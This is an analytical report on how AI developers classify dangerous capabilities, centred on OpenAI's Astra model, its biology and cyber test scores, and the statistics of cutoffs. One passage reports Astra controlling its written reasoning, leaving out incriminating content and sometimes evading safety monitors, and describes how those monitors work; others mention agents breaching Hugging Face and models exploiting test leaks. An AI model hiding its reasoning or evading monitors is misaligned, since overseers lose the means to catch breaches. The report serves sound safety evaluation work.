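Astra is the only case here in which a developer was unsure whether its model had crossed the threshold and then concluded that it had. It is easy to confuse this case with a separate security incident that OpenAI was dealing with in the same weeks. In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident*, the agents were running on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model while OpenAI tested the models' hacking ability with their refusals reduced. OpenAI says Astra was not one of those models.

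OpenAI paused work in response to both the break-in and the Astra results. The table separates the steps by their main cause.

| Step | Main cause | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Stop research runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet | Hugging Face incident | OpenAI restored the work case by case under tighter controls |
| Pause some reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks, including some of Astra's | Hugging Face incident | The pause had ended by 18 August |
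| Hold back larger training runs for future versions of Astra | Higher security standards for training after the incident | OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August |
| Pause internal Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules | Astra assessment | Many workloads were still on hold on 18 August |
| Monitor all use of Astra with tools | Astra assessment | OpenAI extended the monitoring to customers at release |

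The division is not exact. On 18 August, OpenAI gave both events as reasons for slowing down. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But on 1 September, OpenAI tied the two-week pause to the Hugging Face incident. Some of the slowdown came before the Astra finding. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI staff had told a security conference earlier that week that the company was deliberately slowing research to improve security. The two-week pause is therefore poor evidence of what OpenAI does when it cannot rule a threshold out, and the other steps are better evidence.

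On the night of 6 August, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity for Astra. It announced this the next day. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter rules on isolation, network access and the protection of weights, while work that met the rules continued. OpenAI also began stronger tests of its safeguards and said that government agencies and safety organisations would help test the model. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay.

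The new monitoring covered every use of Astra with tools, including training, testing and ordinary internal use. OpenAI later explained that detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it writes each token (a word or part of a word) and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which review the model's actions and available reasoning. If these investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert staff, who have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. Otherwise, OpenAI expects staff to pause the work. The company estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered.

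OpenAI was unsure for 25 days whether Astra met the Critical threshold. On 1 September, after further benchmarks and expert trials, it concluded that Astra did, and that its safeguards were now good enough for release. In tests designed to get around the model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cybersecurity requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI set stricter limits for accounts it considered risky and gave only a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities.

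OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, only two days after the finding on 1 September, but it had been preparing to release the model under the highest tier since early August. The decision on 7 August mattered most for Astra's developers, and the later finding mainly confirmed that the precautions were needed.

One of those precautions, OpenAI's monitoring, also had a weakness because it relies partly on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before it acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could control this reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was more inclined to break rules in general, and it regards training the model to behave well as its main protection. Still, the successful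 evasions show that giving a model a higher tier's safeguards doesn't guarantee they will work as well on that model as they did on earlier ones.

### An unwritten middle tier

In all these cases, "cannot rule out" worked as a separate tier. The developer applied many or all of the higher tier's safeguards and kept testing, without settling the model's actual level. OpenAI's framework doesn't describe such a tier, but the company has used one in two domains. In February 2026 it also treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, the first model to be treated that way.

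The other two developers put more of this in writing. Anthropic did so in its policy at the time, and Google after the Deep Think case, in a report on one model rather than in its framework. If Google cannot rule out that a model has reached a Critical Capability Level (CCL), it designates the model as "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and applies safeguards accordingly. Google added that its decisions include a safety margin for the limits of its tests and threat models.

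The rules still leave open how much doubt is enough. Almost no dangerous capability can literally be ruled out in a strong model, so "cannot rule out" must mean something like a substantial chance, but the developers did not attach a probability to it. For example, Anthropic had defined a middle zone between 50% and 80% on a pair of virology tasks, in which a model needed further evaluation. Claude Sonnet 4 scored in that zone on both tasks, at 55% and 63.5%. Anthropic still released it with the lower level of protection, because it had done much worse than Opus 4 in the planning trial and with the experts. That decision may well have been right, but it means that an unclear result on one test did not put a model in the middle tier.

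A developer that settles one threshold by precaution may soon face the same doubt at the next. The blog post *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (2025) reports that Anthropic determined this later model had not crossed the next CBRN threshold, but qualified its overall assessment by stating what it could not rule out.

### Is the precaution worth its cost?

The main argument for precautionary classification is that a missed danger costs far more than a false alarm. Suppose that a model has probability *p* of having crossed the threshold. Let *L* be the harm that the safeguards would prevent if it has, and *C* the cost of applying them to a model that doesn't need them. Applying them is better on average when

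*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

If the harm that safeguards would prevent is 99 times the harm done by a false alarm, they are worth applying once the probability that the model has crossed the threshold exceeds 1%. The true ratio could be much larger, given the scale of harm the frameworks are meant to prevent. Removing an unnecessary filter is also easier than recovering stolen model weights.

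This is a strong argument, but it depends on *L*, which includes only harm that the safeguards would prevent. If attackers can easily get around them, *L* is much smaller than the total damage a model could do. Also, if *L* is large enough, even a very small probability justifies the safeguards, so the developer would have to apply them to many models that nobody considers borderline.

A third option is to delay release, as OpenAI did with Astra. Anthropic observed that determining a model's status takes longer as models approach a threshold. A precautionary classification let Anthropic release Opus 4 and OpenAI release ChatGPT agent before they had finished determining the models' status. This was more cautious than releasing the models with ordinary safeguards, but less cautious than waiting until testing was conclusive. Whether a precautionary release is acceptable depends mostly on how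 well the safeguards work, so it is odd that the announcements put so much emphasis on uncertainty about the capability.

However, safeguards make a model less useful to people who mean no harm. Anthropic considers some false alarms inevitable, though it expected them to affect only a narrow range of requests. Astra's safeguards seem to have broader effects. OpenAI warned that they could slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks and work that does not appear related to cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* notes that the limits also hinder organisations trying to repair their own systems. OpenAI had by then confirmed that Astra met the threshold, but these effects indicate what could happen if a developer applied similar safeguards to a model that turned out not to need them.

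Developers can reduce this burden by giving trusted users more access. Anthropic exempts some users from some of its filters, and OpenAI plans to expand access for defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. Google similarly offered its new model first to a selected group of cyber defenders (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*). Such programmes help established organisations most, while a student or small company without a track record may have to wait.

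A subtler problem is that the labels become less informative. When OpenAI calls a model High, readers can't tell whether the company has found a dangerous capability or merely failed to exclude one. In a discussion of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, one reader was confused about the difference between a model that had reached ASL-3 and one that Anthropic treated as if it had. Journalists can make the same mistake. On 18 August 2026, Fortune reported that OpenAI had determined that Astra presented a Critical risk, but OpenAI's post that day mentioned only preliminary evidence that it might. The report was wrong at the time, though it turned out to be right two weeks later. Google's designation avoids this problem because the label itself includes the doubt.

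### Reversals

A classification based on uncertainty should change when the uncertainty is resolved. Anthropic said that it might lift Opus 4's protections but did not specify what evidence would be enough. In its statements on ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, OpenAI explained why it chose the higher tier but did not specify the conditions for leaving it.

Google's decision on Deep Think is the only clear reversal among these cases, and Google changed its assessment but not its safeguards. Gemini 3 Pro, the next major model, did not even reach the revised alert threshold for CBRN weapons, but Google kept its safeguards in that domain as a precaution. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) records that it did the same for that model, which was also below the threshold.

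Google had good reasons to keep the safeguards. It had already built them, and it might soon have had to restore them for the more capable models on the way. The same reasons apply to other developers, which suggests that safeguards adopted as a precaution will usually stay. A developer weighing the harm of a false alarm should therefore consider the burden on users over years, not just over the few months it expects further tests to take.

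## How are conflicting test results within one domain turned into a single level?

A safety framework requires one level per domain, but developers run several tests in each, and the results often conflict. ChatGPT agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think both had mixed results in biology. Astra is a better case because OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives most of the scores and many of the cutoffs. In biology, Astra passed three of the four tests for the High level and none of the four for Critical. In cybersecurity, it broke through hardened software in OpenAI's own trials but failed against every fully hardened target in an outside firm's tests.

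### Four tests for one biology threshold

OpenAI believes that a lack of laboratory skill, including tacit knowledge and the ability to troubleshoot experiments, is one of the main obstacles for a novice trying to make a known biological weapon. All four of its tests for the High threshold concern these skills. In the table, refusals get no credit in the raw score but count as correct in the refusal-adjusted score.

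| Test | Questions | Cutoff and its source | Raw score | Refusal-adjusted score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31%, about the 80th percentile of 36 virology experts | 55.78% | 63.11% | Above |
| ProtocolQA (errors in published protocols) | 108 | 54%, the 80th percentile of 19 PhD scientists | 41.36% | 45.37% | Below |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 80%, the score of the experts' most common answers | 63.33% | 90.00% | Above, but only after adjustment |
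| TroubleshootingBench (errors in unpublished protocols) | 156 | 36.4%, the 80th percentile of 12 PhD experts | 48.44% | 63.46% | Above |

OpenAI concluded that Astra should be "precautionarily treated as High". It said studies of how much the model helps people in a real laboratory might still change that.

Whether Astra passes the tacit knowledge test depends on how refusals are scored. Its raw score is equivalent to 38 correct answers out of 60, and its adjusted score, which counts refusals as correct, is equivalent to 54, so it refused 16 questions. The cutoff was 48 correct answers, or 80%. If Astra had guessed on the 16 questions, each of which has four choices, it would have got about four right and scored 70%. SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested Astra for OpenAI, leaves refused questions out of its scores. By that method Astra would have scored 38 out of 44, or 86%, and passed.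 But this assumes that the questions Astra refused were no harder for it than the ones it answered.

OpenAI has a good reason to use the upper estimate, because a model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it. The drawback is that a model's adjusted score rises when it refuses more, reaching 100% if it refuses every question. Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some of the High tests, and OpenAI attributes the large jumps in some scores mostly to safety training rather than to greater ability.

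OpenAI's framework calls for testing a version of the model that almost never refuses, which would avoid this problem. OpenAI used such a version for Critical biology tests, but the published High results evidently come from one that refused about a quarter of the tacit knowledge questions. A score from the version that almost never refuses would have shown much more clearly whether Astra had the knowledge.

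Astra did slightly worse on ProtocolQA, the one test it failed, than on TroubleshootingBench. This is puzzling because ProtocolQA uses well-known published procedures, which a model has probably seen in training. The human experts also did much better on ProtocolQA, which is why its cutoff is so much higher. The two tests may therefore disagree partly because different people set the standard for each.

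The result also depends on which percentile is used as the cutoff. The median score of the 19 scientists who took ProtocolQA was 42%. If OpenAI had used the median, Astra's raw score would have fallen just short, but its adjusted score would have passed, putting Astra above the cutoff on all four tests.

SecureBio's results were also mixed. Astra got the highest scores SecureBio had seen on two virology tests, but it scored 61.6% on another biology test, compared with 67.6% for OpenAI's previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol. More tests might not have resolved the conflict between these results.

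### Any, most or all

A developer could avoid some of this difficulty by deciding in advance how to combine its test results. It could assign the higher level if the model passes any test, if it passes most of them, or only if it passes all of them. It could also weight the results by how much it trusts each test.

These rules lead to different errors. The table shows how the simple rules would perform if each of four tests caught 90% of the models that are over the threshold and wrongly flagged 10% of those that are not, with errors independent across tests. It also shows what the rules would imply for Astra in biology.

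| Rule | Models over the threshold that it catches | Models under the threshold that it flags | Astra, using raw scores | Astra, using adjusted scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any test | 99.99% | 34% | High | High |
| At least three of four | 95% | 0.4% | Not High | High |
| All tests | 66% | 0.01% | Not High | Not High |

The "any test" rule almost never misses a dangerous model, but it flags a third of the safe ones and would flag more if the developer added tests. This gives developers an incentive to test less, since fewer tests could lower the chance of a High rating. Under the "all tests" rule, a developer could instead lower that chance by adding a very hard test.

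Requiring three passes out of four looks best in this example, but the example assumes that the tests err independently. OpenAI's four biology tests cover overlapping skills, and three consist mostly or entirely of troubleshooting, so three passes out of four are weaker evidence than the example suggests. If the tests always erred together, four of them would be no more informative than one, and every rule would catch 90% of dangerous models and flag 10% of safe ones.

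The right rule also depends on what the threshold describes. If a novice must complete several steps to build a weapon, and each test covers a different step, a model that fails one test may leave the novice stuck, so requiring a pass on every test would make sense. If the tests cover alternative routes to the same harm, one pass should be enough. OpenAI's High biology tests are more like repeated measurements of one broad skill than either of these, so it is reasonable to go by the result most of them give.

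OpenAI does not state which rule it uses. Its biology verdict rules out only the "all tests" rule, and could also reflect a judgment that gave earlier models a lot of weight. OpenAI had treated GPT-5.6 Sol as High in biology two months earlier (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026), so placing its more capable successor lower would have taken strong evidence. In AI self-improvement, OpenAI placed Astra below High, but it mentions an indicative threshold for only one of the five tests and doesn't give the value. Astra scored 78.05% on that test, which involves finding bugs in OpenAI's own research experiments.

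The framework also has no rule for how many indicative thresholds a model must pass to get a higher level. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) criticize the framework more broadly for its lack of guarantees. Astra's biology scores illustrate part of the problem, because OpenAI could have ordered a further study, put most weight on ProtocolQA and cleared the model without breaking any written rule. OpenAI used its discretion cautiously, but nothing requires it to do so next time.

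### Agreement below the Critical threshold

The Critical threshold in biology covers models that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that could make a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention when connected to laboratory equipment. OpenAI used four tests to look for signs of Critical capability, and Astra scored below the cutoff on all of them. The table gives the better score where OpenAI tested both the ordinary model and a version trained not to refuse.

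| What the model had to predict | Cutoff | Astra's best score | Source of the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well variants of a virus used in gene therapy package | 0.600 | 0.528 | Internal and external expert guidance |
| How mutations change the function of a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 | Internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts |
| Which animal receptors let bat coronaviruses enter cells | 0.75 | 0.45 | Internal discussion and the same kind of survey |
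| How a virus that infects bacteria evolves (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 | An empirical baseline, internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts |

Here every simple rule for combining the results gives the same level, so OpenAI did not need to choose one. The cutoffs are the uncertain part. For the High tests, OpenAI could compare Astra with scientists who had answered the same questions, but for the Critical tests it relied mainly on expert opinion about what score would be worrying. It wrote that setting a threshold was difficult for three of the four Critical tests. It calls the cutoffs preliminary and expects to change them.

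A modestly lower cutoff could have brought back the problem of conflicting results. If the experts had settled on a cutoff of 0.5 for the gene therapy test, Astra would have passed one test out of four, and OpenAI would have had to decide whether one was enough. GPT-5.6 Sol would also have passed, with 0.529. That is somewhat reassuring, because it means Astra showed no progress over GPT-5.6 Sol on the test where it came closest to the cutoff in absolute terms.

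The tests also leave out much of what the threshold covers. All four concern biological design, but OpenAI's list of obstacles to Critical capability also includes creative ideas, laboratory assistance, operational assistance and laboratory automation. A model could be bad at predicting how proteins behave and still be good at running a laboratory. The four low scores are therefore good evidence that Astra is not an exceptional biological designer, but weaker evidence that it has no other way of reaching Critical.

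OpenAI has since begun to fill this gap. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes tests of a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. In one, the model runs several weeks of simulated laboratory work without further guidance. OpenAI has no indicative threshold for that test yet, so the result can't count as a pass or a failure. OpenAI also asked two leading pandemic scientists to draw dangerous new ideas out of a version of the model with its refusals removed. They found the model weak at open-ended thinking about biological threats. This is only two people's judgment, but it addresses an obstacle that the four design tests barely touch.

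### Two views of Astra's hacking ability

In cybersecurity, OpenAI reports several automated tests but gives no cutoff for any of them. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code, Astra solved 99.2% of the challenges within four attempts, compared with 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On Sandbox Bench, which uses software resembling some of OpenAI's internal systems, Astra defeated 10 of 22 targets, while GPT-5.6 Sol defeated one. These results show a large improvement, but not whether it was large enough to reach the Critical level.

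The most direct evidence came from trials that OpenAI's experts supervised and from separate tests by Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models' offensive abilities. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes Astra as a sharp improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol, but also reports a limit on what Astra could do.

| | OpenAI's expert-led trials | Irregular's FrontierCyber tests |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | A widely used browser and an operating system, both hardened | 226 challenges on real software and hardware |
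| Conditions | Web access and up to 64 AI subagents; experts gave no ideas or direction | An isolated environment without public internet access |
| Successes | Working exploits against both targets | 86 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Limits | Only two targets described | No success on fully hardened targets and none of the seven Elite challenges |

These findings are easier to reconcile than they look, because "hardened" can describe quite different levels of protection. Irregular disabled one of the browser's main defences in at least one of its configurations, and it notes that Astra's success there would not amount to a complete compromise of an ordinary browser. OpenAI's first target also lacked some of the protections in the released product, which the experts found only after Astra had succeeded against it in 29 hours. OpenAI then tested Astra on the official release,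 and it succeeded after another 12 hours. Neither company publishes enough detail to compare its targets with the other's.

The test conditions also differed, and Astra may have done better in OpenAI's trials because it had web access and many copies of itself working together. The threshold concerns what a model can do with suitable tools, so a failure under one set of conditions does not cancel a success under another.

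Astra's failures in Irregular's tests should still count for something. One way to meet OpenAI's threshold is to exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened" systems, and OpenAI describes only two in its trials. Irregular tested Astra on far more targets, and Astra found previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and databases, but not in any fully hardened target. OpenAI's trials are evidence that Astra can attack hardened systems, while Irregular's tests are evidence that it can find flaws in many systems. To conclude that Astra met this condition, OpenAI had to assume that it can combine the two abilities.

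A model also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. This second condition doesn't contain the word "many". On Irregular's tests of long, multi-stage attacks, Astra succeeded at least once in 9 of 10 scenarios and had an average success rate of 59%, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These results are relevant, but Irregular does not report how hardened the targets were. OpenAI did not say which condition it thought Astra had met, although its description of the finding follows the wording of the first.

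If a Critical rating required every test to show Critical capability, Irregular's results would have kept Astra below that level. If one test were enough, OpenAI's trials would have put it there. OpenAI based its conclusion on all the evidence together and gave successes more weight than failures, which is sensible when a missed danger would be so harmful. The conclusion is well supported as a precaution but less secure as a literal finding, because OpenAI has not defined how many systems are "many" or how much protection makes one "hardened".

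Irregular's difficulty grades do not resolve the conflict either. Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium ones and 39% of the Hard ones. Irregular based the grades on predicted difficulty, and Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so the grades are an imperfect guide to how difficult a challenge will be for a model. There were also only seven Elite challenges, and a model that solves one in five such challenges on average would still fail all seven about 21% of the time.

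### When tests stop discriminating

A test is saturated when models do so well on it that it no longer separates them. OpenAI has this problem in all three of its domains. In cybersecurity, it retired both tests it had used to assess High capability because they were saturated. Astra already scored 100% on ExploitBench, one of the tests OpenAI now uses, even at its lowest reasoning effort. OpenAI suspects that the model had seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled another from memory and used that instead. OpenAI then built a version of the test from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended.

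In biology, OpenAI is considering retiring the tacit knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench, both of which Astra passed. Without them, Astra would be above the cutoff on one remaining test and below it on the other. OpenAI would probably still treat Astra as High, but it could no longer say that Astra passed most of the tests.

OpenAI does not explain why TroubleshootingBench counts as nearly saturated when Astra's raw score was only 48%. Some questions may be ambiguous or have disputed answers, which would keep even an excellent model well below 100%. A test can also lose its value long before models reach a perfect score, because if every new model comfortably clears the cutoff, the result is known in advance and no longer helps to decide anything.

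When models were weak, a low score was useful evidence that a model lacked the skill. Once a test is saturated, meaning that all new models score highly, it can't rule out that any of them has crossed the threshold. But a high score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous. The developer then has evidence that the model might be over the threshold and no quick test that could show otherwise.

Harder tests are the obvious replacement, but developers have less experience with them, and their cutoffs are more speculative. A developer that chose its cutoffs after seeing a model's scores could also set them just above those scores. OpenAI says it was working on its new Critical biology tests before it began testing Astra, which is reassuring, but it does not report when it set the cutoffs.

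Some tests also turn out to be flawed rather than too easy. OpenAI retired two of the three tests it had used for Critical capability in biology, even though Astra scored far below the cutoff on both.

One test asked which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. The cutoff was 30%, and Astra scored zero, below GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.6%. Picking one candidate at random would have been right about a fifth of the time, so the zero may reflect how Astra approached the task more than its knowledge of proteins. OpenAI also found that some earlier versions of the model could infer the number of correct answers from a label left in the test software.

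The other retired test scored DNA designs with a computer model rather than in a laboratory. Astra beat a standard design method in 11% of cases, against a cutoff of 90%. But a high score might only have shown that Astra had learned to copy the computer model's mistakes, and a low score might have missed a real improvement. OpenAI had relied partly on these two tests when it found that its earlier models were below Critical. Those findings were probably still right, since the earlier models were weaker, but they had less support than the scores suggested.

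According to the outside summary *Section 2*, Claude Mythos Preview saturated many of Anthropic's concrete evaluations. Like OpenAI, Anthropic therefore relied on judgment calls to conclude that catastrophic risks remained low, and it put less emphasis on ruling thresholds in or out.

The remaining evidence is mostly slow and expensive to collect. OpenAI's framework uses automated tests first, then deeper studies to check their results. Astra's cybersecurity rating suggests that this order is changing, because the most direct evidence came from experts who watched the model work for hours on real targets. The equivalent in biology is a trial in which people do laboratory work with and without a model. Such a trial could show that a model gives novices little practical help despite its high test scores, and it is the only kind of evidence OpenAI names as a possible reason to reverse Astra's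 High rating.

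## How uncertain is a score that lies near a cutoff?

With refusals counted as correct, Astra scored about nine points below the cutoff on ProtocolQA and ten points above the cutoff on the tacit knowledge test. Neither gap is large for tests with so few questions, and a different selection of questions or a different group of experts could have moved either score across its cutoff. The error from these two sources is fairly easy to estimate, but how testers run the model can introduce an error that is larger than both and harder to estimate.

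### The choice of questions

A test contains only some of the questions that testers could have asked. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats them as a random sample from a much larger imaginary pool. The model's true score is the share of the whole pool that it would answer correctly. The standard error measures how far a score on one sample typically strays from the true score. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly,

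standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

Astra's refusal-adjusted score on ProtocolQA is equivalent to 49 correct answers out of 108, or 45.4%. The standard error is √(0.454 × 0.546 / 108), or about 4.8 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 9 points, to each side of the score. If testers drew many samples of questions and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true score. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

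This simple interval works badly on small tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated 80,000 sets of test results with known true scores. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. The formula also fails when a model's score is 0% or 100%. Astra solved none of Irregular's seven Elite challenges, which gives a standard error of zero and wrongly implies that the model could never succeed.

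Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which statisticians have used since 1927. The Wilson interval contains every possible true score that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed one. It calculates the standard error from the possible true score instead of the observed score, so it never shrinks to nothing. With *z* = 1.96, its two ends are

[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

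For the Elite challenges, the interval runs from 0% to 35%. For ProtocolQA, it runs from 36.3% to 54.8%, and the cutoff is 54%. For the tacit knowledge test, where Astra's adjusted score is equivalent to 54 correct answers out of 60, it runs from 79.9% to 95.3%, and the cutoff is 80%. Both cutoffs lie just inside the intervals, so neither test shows, at this level of confidence, which side of the cutoff Astra is on. The intervals for Astra's other two High tests in biology are well above their cutoffs, at 58% to 68% against a cutoff of 31% and 56% to 71% against one of 36.4%.

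The result for the two close tests depends on the method. The simple formula gives 82% to 98% for the tacit knowledge test, which excludes the cutoff. A two-sided 95% Wilson interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, but a developer who only wants to know whether the true score could be on the other side of the cutoff can put the whole 5% at that end. The upper limit for ProtocolQA then falls to 53.3% and the lower limit for tacit knowledge rises to 81.8%, so both intervals exclude their cutoffs. Either a one-sided or a two-sided interval is defensible, but a developer should choose one before seeing the scores.

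### Related questions and repeated runs

These intervals assume that the questions are unrelated, but TroubleshootingBench has three questions on each of 52 laboratory protocols, and a model that understands a protocol will probably do well on all three. The test therefore provides less information than 156 unrelated questions would. Miller corrects for this with a clustered standard error, which adds a term for how strongly the results within each group move together. The clustered error was three times the ordinary one on one reading test with many questions per passage, and 10% larger on another.

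In the worst case for TroubleshootingBench, Astra would get all three questions on each protocol right or all three wrong. The test would then give only as much information as 52 independent questions, and Astra's interval would widen to between 50% and 75%. The whole interval would still be far above the cutoff, so clustering cannot change this result. On a test like ProtocolQA, where the cutoff lies near the end of the interval, even a small correction for clustering could change the result.

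A model may answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Averaging several attempts reduces the error from this inconsistency, but not the error from the choice of questions. In an example where question difficulty is evenly spread, Miller calculates that answering every question twice reduces the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third. Four attempts reduce it by half, and no number of attempts can reduce it by more than two thirds.

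OpenAI probably averaged several runs on ProtocolQA, because Astra's raw score of 41.36% corresponds to 44⅔ correct answers, and a single run would produce a whole number. If there were three runs, and the questions resembled those in Miller's example, the interval would be about a quarter narrower and its upper end would be about 52%, below the cutoff. OpenAI's description of the test doesn't give the number of runs, so readers can't make this correction with any confidence.

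### The cutoff has an error too

OpenAI based its cutoff for TroubleshootingBench on 12 experts, too few to give a good estimate of the 80th percentile of the wider population they are meant to represent.

Order statistics, the scores sorted from lowest to highest, show how poor. Each expert has an 80% chance of scoring below the population's true 80th percentile. The true value lies between the seventh-lowest score and the highest if at least seven of the 12 experts, but not all of them, score below it. The probability of this is

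Σ C(12, *k*) × 0.8^*k* × 0.2^(12 − *k*), summed from *k* = 7 to *k* = 11, ≈ 0.91,

where C(12, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* experts from 12. An interval of about 91% therefore runs from just above the middle of the group to its best member. No two of the 12 scores can give a 95% interval, because there is a 7% chance that all 12 experts fall below the true 80th percentile.

Larger groups of experts give a more precise cutoff, as the table shows. The table's figures depend on the experts being a random sample of the population the cutoff is meant to represent.

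| Test | Experts | Interval for the true 80th percentile | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TroubleshootingBench | 12 | Seventh-lowest score to the highest | 91% |
| ProtocolQA | 19 | 12th-lowest score to the highest | 96% |
| Virology troubleshooting | 36 | 24th-lowest score to the 34th-lowest | 97% |

On ProtocolQA, the median scientist scored 42% and the 80th percentile was 54%. If the scores follow a bell curve, a rough estimate of the cutoff's standard error is a little under 5 points, about the same as the standard error of Astra's score. The two errors are independent, so their combined standard error is the square root of the sum of their squares, or about 6.7 points. Astra missed the cutoff by 8.6 points, only 1.3 times the combined error, so its failure on ProtocolQA is much less certain than the score alone suggests.

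This calculation may overstate the error somewhat. Astra and the scientists answered the same questions, so an unusually hard set would have lowered both scores. Miller shows that comparing two models question by question reduces the error when both tend to miss the same questions, and the same should apply to a model and a group of people. But that comparison requires the results for each question, and OpenAI publishes only totals.

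OpenAI chose the 54% cutoff because it represents expert performance, but another 19 scientists could easily have produced 49% or 59%. The cutoff therefore has its own error, unless all that matters is applying the rule consistently, in which case any number would do. The cutoffs for the Critical biology tests rest mainly on expert opinion, so there is no sample from which to calculate an error.

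An analysis of a different human baseline suggests that systematic error may be a bigger problem than ordinary sampling error. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes people. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) added the uncertainty in those human times to the analysis, which widened the confidence intervals by only 14%. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people, for example because METR had recruited unusually fast workers, would move the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The rate at which time horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The trend is therefore more robust than the level, but capability thresholds are defined by level.

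### Why a score is usually a lower bound

A model's ability is the best result that anyone could get from it with a practical combination of prompts, tools and computing time. Testers try only some of these combinations, so weak elicitation can lead them to underestimate the model's ability but not to overestimate it. Trying more combinations can only raise their best result.

If testers try ten prompts and report the highest score, that score will tend to be slightly inflated because they have partly selected for luck. Rerunning the best prompt on new questions would remove most of this error.

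*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, argues that a capability claim describes only a test configuration unless it states how the capability was elicited. It cites the testing organisation Apollo Research, which observed that models that fail without tools often succeed with better elicitation.

Recent experiments suggest how large the effect is. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). They raised the token limit and let each model summarise its earlier work so that it could continue after filling its context window. Models could also submit many answers, and a task counted as solved if any answer was right. The table gives the average gains in percentage points. The two columns of gains overlap, so they can't be added.

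| Benchmark | Token limit, usual and raised | Gain from the higher limit | Gain from repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
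| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

These gains vary too much for one standard correction to work for every test. Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench are the most similar to the biology tests, because the model answers questions without tools. When the models received no feedback on their answers, the higher token limit added 8.3 points on Humanity's Last Exam and 0.1 on HealthBench. Astra was 8.6 points short of the cutoff on ProtocolQA. If OpenAI used a similarly tight limit, weak elicitation could explain nearly all of that gap or almost none of it, and only an experiment on ProtocolQA could determine how much.

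The gains from repeated answers also depend on the threat. On Humanity's Last Exam, they averaged 25.2 points when the model learned whether each answer was correct and 9.3 when it didn't. A hacker usually finds out quickly whether an exploit works, so a cybersecurity test should give the model that feedback. A novice working on a biological weapon may wait weeks for an ambiguous result and wouldn't know which answer to follow, so a score that counts the best of many answers could overstate how much the model helps.

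A fixed token limit tends to understate the capabilities of newer models more than those of older ones. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving early, while later ones mostly kept gaining as the limit rose. AISI ran ten models on 71 hacking challenges, and all ten were still improving at 50 million tokens, the highest limit it allowed. In separate work with Irregular, AISI found that recent models could productively use 10 to 50 times more tokens than typical cybersecurity tests allow, and some solved tasks that no model had solved before. A developer that keeps the same limit from one model to the next may therefore underestimate how fast its models are approaching a threshold.

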